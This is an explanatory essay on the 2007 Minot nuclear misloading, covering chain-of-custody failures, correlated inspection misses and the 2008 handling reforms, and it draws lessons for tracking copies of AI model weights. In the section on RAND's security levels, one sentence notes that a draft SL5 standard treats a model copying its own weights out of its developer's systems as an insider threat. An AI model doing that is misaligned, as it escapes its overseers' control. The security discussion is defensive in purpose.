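# Chain of custody after the 2007 Minot nuclear misloading, and what it implies for tracking AI model weights between facilities

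## What it means to track a warhead or a model file

On 30 August 2007 a US Air Force B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The people who loaded and flew the missiles thought they were unarmed, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the warheads. Companies that build advanced AI models have a related worry, because a training run produces a file that usually exists in several copies, some of which move between data centres and cloud providers. Could such a company say where every copy is at any given moment, and how soon would it notice one in the wrong place?

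Tracking a warhead means keeping a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held it, where and when, with both sides confirming each handover.

### Four things to know about an item

The operator of a custody system must know what each item is, where it is, who holds it, and whether the records are accurate. Much of this information can fit on one sheet of paper. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Accountability Procedures* (2026), the manual now in force, requires a custody transfer document, AF Form 504, for weapons on their way to a bomber. The officer accountable for the stock records the serial numbers of the warheads, the missiles, and the pylon, the mounting that carries six cruise missiles under one wing of a B-52. At the flight line, a custodian adds the aircraft's tail number. Each person who takes custody of the weapons along the way adds another entry.

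The form needs three kinds of serial number because the objects sit on or inside one another. A clerk may have the right number for a missile and still be wrong about the warhead in it. If reading a warhead's number during a count would mean taking an assembled weapon apart, the Air Force has staff use the number in certified configuration records instead, so that part of the count relies on the records it is supposed to check.

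A model file has no stamped serial number, but a developer can identify it by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. By comparing hashes, the developer can quickly check whether a file is the model it appears to be. However, exact copies have the same hash, while no two warheads of a type should share a serial number. To tell copies apart, the developer has to record the device and location of each.

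A custody record needs separate entries for where a weapon is and who is accountable for it, because the base storing a weapon may not be the base accountable for it. For example, if an aircraft on its way overseas has to stop and temporarily unload its nuclear cargo, the accountable officer at the stopover signs for the cargo and stores it, but does not enter it in the base's own account unless instructed to. A cloud provider that stores a developer's weights is in a comparable position, because it has the file while the developer keeps the record.

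Reconciliation means comparing the records with what is physically or digitally present and explaining every difference. At each Air Force site, the accountable officer and an independent verifying officer do this twice a year. They go through the storage locations with a blank worksheet and write down each item's serial number as they see it. They compare the sheet with the stockpile database listing only after they finish counting, so that they don't have the expected answer in front of them during the count. If an item is missing from the shelves, they look for an active custody form showing that an operational unit has it. If a difference remains, they count again from the beginning. If the second count doesn't resolve it, the unit immediately notifies its higher headquarters and determines whether it must report an "Empty Quiver", the military's term for a nuclear weapon that is lost,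 stolen, seized or destroyed.

### Custody, inventory and security

These three words overlap in ordinary speech, and the differences matter for what follows.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) defines custody as responsibility for controlling, moving and transferring nuclear weapons and components, and for access to them. Someone has custody at all times. When a custodian permanently leaves the weapons, the U.S. Air Force requires an authorised successor to check the serial numbers against the document and sign. The Air Force also separates custody from accountability, which is the duty to keep accurate and auditable records, so an accountable officer might never handle the property.

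Access, which the Department's definition mentions, matters more for a file than for a missile. Anyone who can read a whole file can copy it, while someone who reaches a missile still has to move 1,700 kilograms of metal.

An inventory is a periodic count, and it is correct only for the time of the count. Under the Air Force's procedure, once a team has counted a storage location, the unit tries to stop anything from entering or leaving it, and the team counts it again if something does move. Between inventories, only the custody records show where things are. A 36-hour absence like the one in 2007 could easily begin and end between two half-yearly counts.

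Security is protection against intruders and against misuse by insiders. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) defines it as protection against loss of custody, theft or diversion of a weapon system, and against unauthorised access, sabotage and other malicious damage. Security therefore includes protecting custody, but either can fail without the other. At Minot, custody failed without a break-in, when the Air Force's own personnel moved the missiles in what they took to be an ordinary transfer. Conversely, an armed theft could succeed even if the custody records were perfect.

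With AI models, security also depends on tracking, because a developer cannot guard a copy it has forgotten. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways an attacker might reach a model, including finding an additional, less secure copy. A company may spend heavily on protecting its main store and still have the model stolen from a researcher's old test server.

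Nuclear surety is the US military's broader term for the policies, procedures and controls that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. The Department of Defense sets four surety standards for a weapon system: prevent a nuclear yield from an accident, prevent deliberate arming or launch without proper orders, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and ensure adequate security. The Department defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not occur. Tracking the weapons is a small part of surety, but much of the rest relies on it, because a crew that does not know it has a live warhead will not know to apply the special rules for handling one.

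### The missile

The missiles on the 2007 flight were AGM-129 Advanced Cruise Missiles, which the Air Force was retiring. Each was a small pilotless jet, 6.35 metres long, that could carry one W80-1 nuclear warhead. A B-52 could carry twelve of the missiles under its wings, six on each pylon. Minot's crews were supposed to remove the warheads before sending the missiles to Barksdale.

The same missile could also carry a training, test or inert device in place of a live warhead. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, wrote in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) that there was "no externally apparent difference" between missiles with these payloads. A person standing beside the pylon could count six missiles correctly without learning whether they were armed. To find out, someone had to check each missile's payload or trust a sign or document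 that another person had put there.

In most other respects, a missile is easy to track. The Air Force had about 460 of this type. Moving a pylon of them took a trailer, a tow vehicle, a loading crew and a waiting aircraft. A missile can also be in only one place, so moving it to Barksdale leaves an empty space at Minot that anyone who checks can see.

### The weights file

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, when a program repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's outputs. To run the model, a user also needs its architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together, along with suitable software and enough computing power. The weights are the expensive part to produce, but someone who copies the finished file pays none of the training cost. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra,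 both 2023 models.

The size of the file follows from simple multiplication:

file size ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The parameters are the individual learned numbers. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up 10¹² bytes, or about one terabyte (TB). The same model takes up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter and 0.5 TB at half a byte per parameter.

A recent public example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model card, *Kimi K3*, gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters, and the software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Moonshot reached this size by quantization, which stores each number with less precision to save space.

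Quantization makes it harder to define what counts as one item. A developer may keep a model at several levels of precision, each in a separate file with its own size and hash, and a thief might find any of them nearly as useful as the original. An inventory that searched only for the original's hash would miss the other versions.

A file of one or two terabytes fits on a single portable drive, but it is large for something stolen over a network. RAND counted this in the defender's favour because size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A chain of custody could not cover the know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that techniques and design ideas generally do not exist as a single digital artefact, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. Weights are at least a definite object that somebody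 can name, measure and look for.

Model weights are seldom a single object in one place. RAND describes five settings in which a developer may have to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation on the premises of another organisation that runs the model independently. Each setting requires the weights, or a version of them, on machines that can run the model, and backups add more copies. So there may be many legitimate copies even without any theft.

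An illegitimate copy of the weights is serious because it removes the developer's control over how the model is used. Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, so the developer can refuse dangerous requests, keep logs, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. A thief who has the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can do none of these things.

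RAND found that such a thief would need only two other things: computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture. In 2024 it estimated that running a model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief would still have to find the hardware, which for the largest models means many specialised chips, but this is not much of an obstacle for a state or a well-funded criminal group. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the file.

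The trade publication SecurityWeek noted that a capable intruder can copy a model file without altering the original. The developer cannot recall the copy afterwards. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

None of this applies to a model like Kimi K3, whose weights anyone may download. As RAND points out, securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. Custody is a problem for developers who keep their weights closed or have not yet decided whether to release them.

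### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report also introduced a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and is defined by the kind of attacker that a system could probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs and experienced hackers who attack at random. SL2 covers most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than a hundred of them a year. SL5 requires only that a developer could plausibly claim to stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. From SL2 up, it expects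 a developer to regulate and monitor copies of the weights across its network.

The scale is still in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for the top level, meant to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. It describes the adversary as the equivalent of a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It also treats a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the developer's systems as a form of insider threat, but leaves specific defences against this to later versions. In July 2026 RAND adapted its original framework to algorithmic know-how, again with five levels.

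## How six armed missiles left Minot and were found at Barksdale

By late August 2007, Minot's crews had already sent more than 200 cruise missiles to Barksdale, according to *How warheads made an unplanned flight*, the Los Angeles Times' version of the Washington Post's reporting. On 29 August a team collected two pylons for the next flight, but maintenance staff had removed the warheads from only one.

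The most detailed public account of what went wrong is Major General Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*. Air Combat Command, which then ran the Air Force's bombers, appointed him the day after the flight, and he interviewed more than 70 witnesses. The public version leaves out their names, so most people involved are known only by their jobs.

### A swap that reached only some of the paperwork

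The mistake began two weeks earlier, on 16 August, when Minot's munitions squadron met to schedule the following week's work. The meeting's slides listed pylons G2203 and G2377 as the pair for the next flight. After the section representatives had signed the cover sheet, someone replaced G2203 with G2358, whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. Raaberg concluded that the sergeant in charge of weapons maintenance had probably ordered the change, but he found no record that anyone had approved it.

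Schedulers put the new number into a detailed list of tasks but did not correct the slides. Maintenance staff prepared G2358 and G2377 for the flight, while G2203 stayed in its storage shelter with six warheads inside.

The squadron's supervisors ran their meetings from the slides. On 22 August the slides for the week of the flight again showed G2203 and G2377, and the operations officer signed the cover page. The supervisors hurried through the next day's meeting because the maintenance building was about to lose power for scheduled work. A representative of the handling section, whose teams tow the pylons, wrote down both numbers and copied them onto a whiteboard.

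Accounts differ on which document was wrong. The Defense Science Board found the swap on the movement plan but not in the internal documents that crews used for daily work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) instead places the swap on the informal slides and says it was missing from the official schedule. Raaberg's evidence supports the Defense Science Board, but the uncorrected slides fed into the next official schedule, so by 29 August the schedule that the wing commander had approved also listed G2203. The team that towed the armed pylon was following an approved order, and anyone who compared the whiteboard with the official schedule would have found that they matched.

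Two other records at Minot had the correct information about pylon G2203. The munitions controllers' tracking software listed it as carrying nuclear warheads, and still did when Raaberg wrote his report. Each pylon also had a build-up sheet with the serial numbers of its missiles and warheads, but the maintenance section left that sheet out of the paperwork for the flight. Nobody compared either record with the schedule before the pylon moved.

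### From the shelter to the wing

The Defense Science Board counted four groups that should have verified before take-off what the missiles carried: the breakout crew, which opens the storage shelter; the convoy crew, which tows the pylons; the crew chief, who accepts them at the aircraft; and the aircrew. To check, a person shines a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window in the missile and reads the label on the payload. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the label would identify a warhead as nuclear and a training device as "inert", while a payload for these flights would be painted white and labeled "tactical ferry".

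Minot's handling team opened its first shelter at 08:20 on 29 August and brought out G2377, the pylon with inert payloads. At 08:49 it opened a second shelter, which held G2203 and four other pylons. The rules required the breakout crew to check every missile in the shelter before any other work began there. The Defense Science Board said a proper check takes about 45 minutes. The team took G2203 out at 09:12, and Raaberg judged that it could not have checked all five pylons by then.

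The witnesses disagreed about who should have inspected G2203. One sergeant testified that he gave the job to two colleagues while he and another airman inspected the rest of the shelter. He did not see a flashlight or checklist in use at G2203, so he asked whether it was "good to go" and was told yes. An airman he named denied getting the instruction. Raaberg believed the airman, who was new to the job and thought his part was to open the doors.

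The convoy crew should have made its own check before connecting a vehicle to the pylon. But the tow drivers belonged to the same handling team as the people opening the shelter, and they all went in together. A driver began hooking up G2203 while the breakout check was supposedly still going on. The driver who towed G2377 admitted skipping the check on that pylon because he was "under the impression that this package for sure was Tac Ferry", which it was. Neither driver looked through a window, and nobody mentioned that G2377 had paper signs marking it as a ferry load while G2203 had none. By then the Air Force had dropped the signed custody form for bomber weapons, so no one had to write down a serial number at the handover.

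One person objected, a supervisor in the maintenance bay. During the morning, the assistant chief of the handling section mentioned to her by telephone that the team was moving G2203. She told him that it had never been through her shop and was not ready, and he promised to get back to her. He then checked a ferry schedule on a shared computer drive, which did not list G2203, and called a member of the team at the shelter, who told him that he had the wrong schedule and that the section chief had written G2203 on the whiteboard. The assistant chief found G2203 on the whiteboard and on another schedule, and let the tow go ahead. He never called the supervisor back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation if he had.

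At 09:25 the munitions control centre approved the tow to the aircraft. The controller on duty should have looked up both pylons in the tracking software first, but he did not. He testified that nobody had trained him to do so for ferry loads. By 09:44 the pylons were at the bomber.

A loading crew then attached the missiles to the wings. It is unclear whether anyone had a duty to check the payloads at this point, so there may have been only three real checks rather than four. According to the Defense Science Board, the crew chief accepts a load only after verifying what it carries. Raaberg found no such duty for the loading crew in the technical manuals. The loading crew had to confirm that each missile's arming device showed a white "S" for safe, and did so for all twelve, but a missile carrying a nuclear warhead can also show "safe". The two accounts may describe different people, the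 crew chief and the loading crew. But Raaberg's report does not mention a payload check by a crew chief, and it recommends adding one for the loading crew.

Loading took until 17:12, partly because the crew had trouble attaching the right-hand pylon, which carried the inert payloads. The B-52 then stayed on the flight line overnight. The Air Force posts extra guards around aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, but nobody ordered them for this one. The Los Angeles Times described its protection as the base's chain-link fence and roving patrols.

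The aircrew, which had come from Barksdale to fly the missiles home, arrived at the aircraft at 06:45 on 30 August. Its radar navigator had to check the payload of every missile on both wings, but looked at only one, on the right-hand pylon. (The Los Angeles Times reported that the navigator examined all six on that side, but Raaberg had the navigator's written statement.) If the navigator had picked any missile on the left wing, the flight would not have taken place.

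The navigator said training had covered only a spot check. Others in the squadron described the same habit, though most witnesses thought even a spot check should include both pylons. The squadron had sent the smallest crew the flight manual allowed, so there was no second weapons-qualified navigator to share the inspection. The aircraft's forms also lacked the entry that should have shown a completed weapons check. The bomber took off at 08:40.

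### Why Barksdale's ground crew found the warheads

The B-52 landed at 11:23 and waited for most of the day. According to the U.S. Air Force's timeline, a crew took the pylons off the wings between 19:20 and 20:37. A convoy crew then prepared to tow them to storage. One member shone a flashlight into a missile on the left-hand pylon, a check Minot's convoy crew had not made, saw a warhead and called a supervisor. They checked the other missiles and found five more warheads. The airmen at the aircraft guarded the area until security forces came, and the pylons were in a secure shelter by 23:00.

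These airmen had no more reason for suspicion than anyone at Minot. They had come expecting a routine unloading of inert missiles, but unlike the crews at Minot, they followed the procedure. The Defense Science Board pointed out that a single checklist covers nuclear-capable cruise missiles whatever is inside them, so a crew should always check the payload, even when it believes it knows what the missile carries.

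Luck alone may not explain why this crew was the careful one. Raaberg thought that Barksdale's maintenance organisation was well run and would have caught Minot's scheduling error, but that its aircrews had lost much of their practice with nuclear weapons. At Minot he found poor maintenance scheduling, but an experienced officer had trained the aircrews to check each missile, and Raaberg believed they would have stopped the flight. The missiles therefore passed through Minot's maintenance organisation and a Barksdale aircrew, the weaker group at each base, before they reached Barksdale's maintenance organisation. Raaberg was judging what people would have done, and he already knew the outcome. His view does fit the fact that the same wing supplied both the navigator who missed the warheads and the crew that found them.

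Accounts differ on the timing of the discovery. The Los Angeles Times reported that the ground crew arrived at 20:30, the convoy crew arrived at 20:45, and a supervisor confirmed the find by about 22:00. Air & Space Forces Magazine places the discovery before the left-hand pylon came off the wing, but the official accounts place it afterwards. In *flying nuclear bombs* (2007), the nuclear weapons analyst Hans Kristensen noted that early reports also disagreed on the number of warheads, with some sources saying five and others six. The Department of Energy's *Declassification Determination* (2010) confirmed that the pylon held six missiles with nuclear warheads.

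### How the hours add up

Readers can check the 36-hour figure against the U.S. Air Force's timeline. Both bases are in the same time zone, so the times need no conversion.

| Stage for the armed pylon | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the shelter, towing and waiting | 09:12, 29 August | 10:14 | 1 h 02 min |
| Loading of the aircraft | 10:14 | 17:12 | 6 h 58 min |
| Parked at Minot | 17:12 | 08:40, 30 August | 15 h 28 min |
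| Flight | 08:40 | 11:23 | 2 h 43 min |
| On the ground at Barksdale, including unloading | 11:23 | 20:37 | 9 h 14 min |
| Total | | | 35 h 25 min |

The loading took about seven hours. Press reports of eight hours appear to count from 09:12, when the pylon left the shelter. The total time until discovery can fairly be given as about 36 hours, though the exact figure depends on the start and end points. It is 36 hours and 17 minutes counting from the opening of the first shelter at 08:20, and nearly 37 hours from the pylon's departure to the later discovery time reported in the press.

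For more than 23 of those hours the aircraft was parked, either overnight at Minot or during the day at Barksdale before the unloading began. The procedures called for payload checks when crews opened, towed, accepted or flew the missiles, so no crew had a reason to look inside them while the bomber was parked.

### Why the checks failed together

Four checks ought to be very hard to get past. Suppose that each crew would miss an armed pylon 5% of the time, and that a miss by one crew does not make a miss by the next any more likely. (The 5% is only for illustration, since nobody measured the real rate.) The chance that all four crews miss the same pylon is then

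0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625

or once in every 160,000 armed pylons that someone sends out by mistake. With three checks instead of four, it is once in 8,000. The Air Force had only about 460 of these missiles, enough for 77 pylons. Even if crews had left the warheads in every one of them, the chance of any pylon getting past four such checks would have been about one in 2,000.

But the multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that one crew's miss gives no information about whether the next crew will miss too. Now imagine crews that check perfectly on nine jobs out of ten. On the tenth job, all of them believe that the missiles are inert, and each crew skips its check half the time. Any one crew still misses 5% of armed pylons overall, because 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The chance that all four miss the same pylon, however, is

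0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00625

or once in 160, which is a thousand times as often. An inspector who tested the crews one at a time would measure the same 5% in both cases and could not tell the strong system from the weak one.

Minot's situation was worse than this example. An armed pylon could go out on a ferry flight only if the schedule listed it as inert, so every crew would start with the same false belief. The crews' careful checks on ordinary days therefore offered no protection against this error. If each of the four crews skips its check half the time under that belief, the error gets through once in 16 times.

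The investigations found several ways one crew's mistake carried over to the next. The breakout crew and the tow drivers belonged to the same team and worked from the same whiteboard. Some witnesses described drivers who would skip their own check if a colleague said it had already been done, which left one check instead of two. The Defense Science Board interviewed other crews and found that some did not take "verify" in their checklists to mean a physical check. A crew that verifies a missile only by consulting the schedule will repeat any error in it. Raaberg wrote that the squadron's staff, from its commander down to the shop sergeants, "all assumed the other was doing their job".

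In the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007), Major General Richard Newton counted five procedural errors: the incomplete check in the shelter, the early hook-up, the tow crew's failure to look, the control centre's failure to consult its database, and the navigator's partial inspection. He called the sequence unprecedented. The errors were less of a coincidence than such a list can suggest. Members of one team made the first three in one shelter within about 20 minutes, and all five became much more likely once everyone expected inert missiles.

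Three sources of information at Minot did not depend on the faulty slides: the labels behind the windows, the tracking software, and the maintenance supervisor's knowledge of what her own shop had worked on. Any of them could have stopped the flight, but only the supervisor's knowledge was used. She raised the right objection, but the assistant chief checked it against a whiteboard and a schedule that both contained the original mistake, and he took their agreement as confirmation that they were right. A company could make the same error with model weights if it ran several automated checks that all read the same list of storage locations.

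One of Raaberg's many recommendations was that crews use a radiation detector on any missile leaving the storage area. This check would also fail if a crew skipped it, but the reading comes from the missile, so an error in the schedule would not affect it.

### Whether the Air Force lost custody

The Pentagon maintained from the start that custody had not been lost. At the October 2007 briefing, Newton told reporters that the weapons "never left the custody of airmen" and were never unsecured. Reporters asked more than once whether the warheads had been less secure because people didn't know what they were, and each time he replied that they had been secure.

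Four months later the argument went to Congress. At a hearing transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the committee's chairman, Senator Carl Levin, said that the Air Force had "lost control and knowledge" of six warheads. Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell, speaking for the Air Force, repeated that the weapons were "always in the hands of America's airmen". When Levin asked whether the pilots had known they were carrying nuclear weapons, Darnell said they had not and agreed that this made a difference. He explained that he had meant only that the weapons had never gone anywhere other than the aircraft. He also conceded that the extra guards had been absent at Minot, which Newton had avoided saying. *What Went Wrong At Minot* (2007), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, was blunter and described the warheads as "out of custody for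 36 hours".

The two sides meant different things by "custody." If it means physical possession, the Air Force never lost it. The warheads were always on an Air Force base or in an Air Force bomber, and no outsider is known to have come near them. But the Department of Defense defines custody as a responsibility, and nobody can carry out that responsibility for warheads they do not know are there. By that standard, the chain of custody broke when the tow team took G2203 out of its shelter, and it stayed broken until the flashlight check at Barksdale.

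The bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, and nobody switched on their electronics during the flight. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, confirmed that the missiles' codes were not compromised.

The crew could, however, have dropped the missiles. In an emergency a B-52 can shed weight by jettisoning single missiles or a whole pylon, and this crew would have believed it was dropping dummies. Levin asked whether plutonium could then escape. Retired General Larry Welch, who had led the Defense Science Board's inquiry, answered that it could only if the warhead's conventional explosive detonated, which he considered very unlikely. The Air Force later told the committee in writing that the chance of plutonium being released by crushing or puncture in an aircraft accident was very small but not zero. The warheads' explosive was designed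 to resist fire and impact. Older weapons lacked such an explosive, and in 1966 two of them scattered plutonium over part of Spain after a bomber collided with a tanker aircraft.

Theft would also have been easier than usual, because an intruder at either base would have faced only ordinary flight-line security. If a missile had disappeared, the Air Force would at first have believed it was missing an inert one. Nothing suggests that anyone outside the Air Force knew of the opportunity, but this was not due to deliberate secrecy, since the people who would normally have kept the warheads' location secret did not know it either.

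Nobody at Minot noticed that the six warheads were gone, although G2203 had left a visible empty space in the second shelter. The schedule called for G2203 to leave, so people expected the space. The prepared pylon, G2358, was still at Minot when it should have been on its way to Louisiana. A simple count would not have revealed the error, because two pylons and twelve missiles were due to go and that many went. To notice it, someone had to compare the numbers on the departing pylon with the tracking software, or look inside the missiles.

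After the discovery, the Air Force counted every nuclear weapon in its custody and found no other discrepancies.

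## Handling rules after 2007: separate storage, visible markings and signed handovers

The U.S. Air Force issued new handling rules, *Nuclear Weapons Maintenance Procedures* (2008), on 17 January 2008, less than five months after the flight. They replaced an edition from May 2007. The Sun Journal reported that units had 45 days to implement them and that the document does not mention the flight. Many of the rules restore precautions that the bomber bases had once taken but had let lapse.

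### Three controls that had lapsed

Crews used to check serial numbers and sign a form each time bomber weapons passed from one crew to the next. The Air Force dropped this requirement for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of intercontinental missiles. Officials justified the difference to the Defense Science Board by saying that missile warheads routinely leave the base for their launch sites, while bomber weapons move only around the base, for exercises.

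By 2007 that reason no longer fitted Minot, because the base was regularly flying missiles to Louisiana. Officials could still say that no bomber weapon left the base only if someone had removed the warheads from every missile on every ferry flight, and the signed serial-number check would have been a good way to confirm that.

Raaberg found that the old form, AF Form 504, dated 1978, still existed. Anyone in the Air Force could download it, but he knew of nobody who used it.

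Signing had not disappeared completely. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the Air Force's Air University, found that under Minot's local procedure the aircraft's crew chief signed for the missiles, despite having no training in nuclear weapons. At Barksdale, a load team chief with that training signed instead. The study could not establish why the bases differed. Minot's crew chief signed without checking the missiles, so the signature gave no protection. The old form had been useful because people had to read the numbers on the weapons before they signed.

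The second lapse was in the markings. Air Force rules required units to make inert missiles easy to recognise but let each unit choose how. Crews had once put placards on several sides of an inert pylon and orange cones around it. By 2007 Minot's crews were taping up sheets of ordinary paper that read "TAC FERRY PACKAGE" or "TAC FERRY LOAD". Raaberg found that the number of sheets and their placement varied, and that no procedure governed who could take them down.

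Live and inert missiles could also share a shelter. Accounts differ on how long this had been allowed. Spencer and colleagues write that the Air Force prohibited it until at least 1992, and that nobody could find a record of the change. Raaberg writes that Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers until 1992, regularly mixed them, and that its regulations allowed this if the unit kept the two kinds visibly apart. Raaberg's account is more specific, so it is probably the better guide to what bases did. By 2007, according to Spencer and colleagues, Minot mixed them because it was short of storage space.

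The Defense Science Board found that the bomber bases had gradually simplified their work without adequate review by anyone above the wing, the unit that runs a base's bombers, so no single decision explains all this. For example, Spencer and colleagues report that the loading crew's checklist had once included a status check of each missile. Someone removed that step during the previous ten years, and it is not clear that headquarters knew.

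### What the investigators recommended and what the Air Force ordered

The January rules, as amended in May 2008, follow the recommendations closely in some places and depart from them in others.

| Control | Recommendation | Rule in the 2008 instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Defense Science Board: keep nuclear weapons apart from everything else, including cruise missiles without warheads | Separate structures or cells; exceptions only as a last resort, with approval from the command above the base |
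| Markings | Raaberg: one standard placard that "shouts" | Cones or stanchions, ropes and placards for all non-nuclear munitions |
| Handover | Defense Science Board: serial-number check and signature for any nuclear-capable cruise missile leaving the storage area | Serial-number check and signature on Form 504 for nuclear weapons and warheads |
| Movement | Defense Science Board: wing commander approves any movement outside the storage area | Wing commander decides which posts may receive custody |
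| Responsibility | Raaberg: squadron and wing commanders formally take custody of the stock | One person is both accountable officer and weapons custodian |

The instruction was an early part of the reforms. In February 2008 Lieutenant General Darnell told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Air Force had completed 41 of the investigations' 124 recommendations, or about a third, although he wrote in his statement for the same hearing that it had completed nearly a quarter.

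### Separate shelters and better signs

Raaberg thought that separate shelters would reduce the kind of human error that caused the flight. That needs some qualification. The handling team took the armed pylon that the schedule listed, and the inert one came from a different shelter, so the team did not confuse two pylons stored side by side.

Separate storage would also have helped because an order to collect an inert pylon makes no sense if the shelter holds only live weapons. The section chief could have seen the problem while writing on the whiteboard, and the controller could have seen it when the team asked for permission to tow. Neither would have had to go to the shelter and check the pylon with a flashlight. They would still have had to notice it, but a building's purpose rarely changes and everyone who works there knows it, so this rule would probably have stopped the error before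 the pylon moved.

The Board also wanted separate storage because keeping nuclear and non-nuclear weapons together gives people unnecessary access to the nuclear ones. A crew collecting unarmed missiles for a ferry flight should not need to open a shelter that holds nuclear warheads.

The last-resort exception weakens the separate-storage rule, since a base as short of space as Minot would have grounds to ask for it. Crews would then depend on the markings to tell nuclear from non-nuclear weapons in the same shelter.

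In this system, the Air Force puts placards on inert missiles rather than live ones, which is safer. If a placard falls off, a crew that follows the rules will treat the inert missile as live and lose some time. If live missiles carried the placards, losing a placard could make a warhead look harmless.

The drawback is that the crew has to notice when a marking is missing. Nobody at Minot reacted to the missing signs on pylon G2203, though surveillance photographs clearly show the difference between the two pylons. A missing paper sign may only mean that the tape came loose. Cones and ropes are harder to overlook, so a pylon without them would look wrong as soon as the crew opened the door. Better markings would have improved the odds of catching the error, but a crew in a hurry could still have ignored their absence.

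A ferry placard on an armed pylon would be worse than no placard. Raaberg wanted placards that people could not easily remove without a work order, which would also make it harder to move one to the wrong pylon. The 2008 instruction sets the placard wording for trainers, empty items and two kinds of test equipment. It has no placard for ferry payloads, although it requires units to store them separately.

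### The signed handover and its gap

Under the 2008 rules, the base's accountable officer fills in three copies of Form 504, then goes to the shelter and checks the weapons' serial numbers with the tow driver or the head of the breakout crew, who signs for the weapons. The officer keeps one copy. The load crew chief reads the numbers again before loading, and the aircrew later checks the ones it can still reach. Two people must receive the weapons together, and both must look at the numbers.

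The procedure for intercontinental missiles adds a remote check. The accountable officer faxes a copy of the form to the crew that controls the missile from its launch centre. After fitting the warhead assembly, the team at the launch site contacts that crew to confirm the serial number. The crew checks the number against the faxed copy, which did not travel with the warhead, so an error or alteration on the team's copy would show up.

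If the Air Force had applied the bomber procedure to every nuclear-capable missile in August 2007, as the Board later recommended, the accountable officer would have had to enter the serial numbers of any warheads on G2203. The meeting slides identified only the pylons, so the officer would have needed the build-up sheet, which correctly listed six nuclear warheads. The officer would then have found the mistake while doing the paperwork, before anyone opened the shelter. The procedure still depends on the officer filling in the form properly, but the officer does not have to suspect anything.

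The rule the Air Force adopted is narrower. Its custody chapter covers nuclear weapons and warheads, and everyone at Minot believed that G2203 carried none. Nobody would have prepared a form for it, so the pylon could have left the shelter as it did in 2007. On its own, the new handover rule would not have stopped the error or exposed it sooner.

A procedure that begins only when people know they have a live weapon cannot catch one they believe is inert. The instruction's requirement for a technical and safety adviser when nuclear weapons move outside the restricted area has the same weakness. The Board's wording avoided it by covering any missile that could carry a warhead. Without that wording, the Air Force depends on separate storage and markings to catch a live missile scheduled as inert.

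### Approvals, checklists and working hours

Requiring the wing commander's approval would have done little to prevent the misloading, because the commander had already approved a schedule that included G2203 and a second signature would have approved the same wrong number. The Board had a broader reason for recommending it, having found significant confusion about who could authorise the movement of nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the Air Force adopted the recommendation. Under the custody chapter, the wing commander chooses which posts may receive weapons, which controls who takes part in a movement rather than whether it happens.

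Raaberg was also concerned about rank. The accountable officer he interviewed, a lieutenant, said that he alone answered for the warheads. Raaberg wanted the squadron and wing commanders to accept formal custody of the stock when they took command. The U.S. Air Force's January rules instead made one person both accountable officer and weapons custodian.

Having the same officer hold the weapons and keep their records puts someone who knows the records in the shelter when weapons leave. But the rules call for this officer only when weapons move, and a ferry load believed to be inert would not have counted as a weapons movement. The arrangement also leaves the officer keeping records of weapons in their own custody. As a safeguard, the Air Force has an officer from outside the section review every custody form twice a year.

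One of several other rules on how crews work says that the team chief must read each step of a procedure aloud, wait for a team member to acknowledge it and carry it out, and then tick it off. The sergeant at Minot would have broken this rule by accepting a colleague's word that G2203 was "good to go". The team could still have broken it, as it broke others that morning, but the skipped check would have been more obvious to everyone in the shelter.

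Crews must also stop when they meet an unknown or unusual condition, and only a flight chief or someone more senior may let them continue. The maintenance supervisor's telephone objection should have counted as such a condition. If the assistant chief had treated it as one, the decision would have gone to someone above him. But a stop rule only helps if people recognise that it applies, and he treated the objection as a question about which schedule was right.

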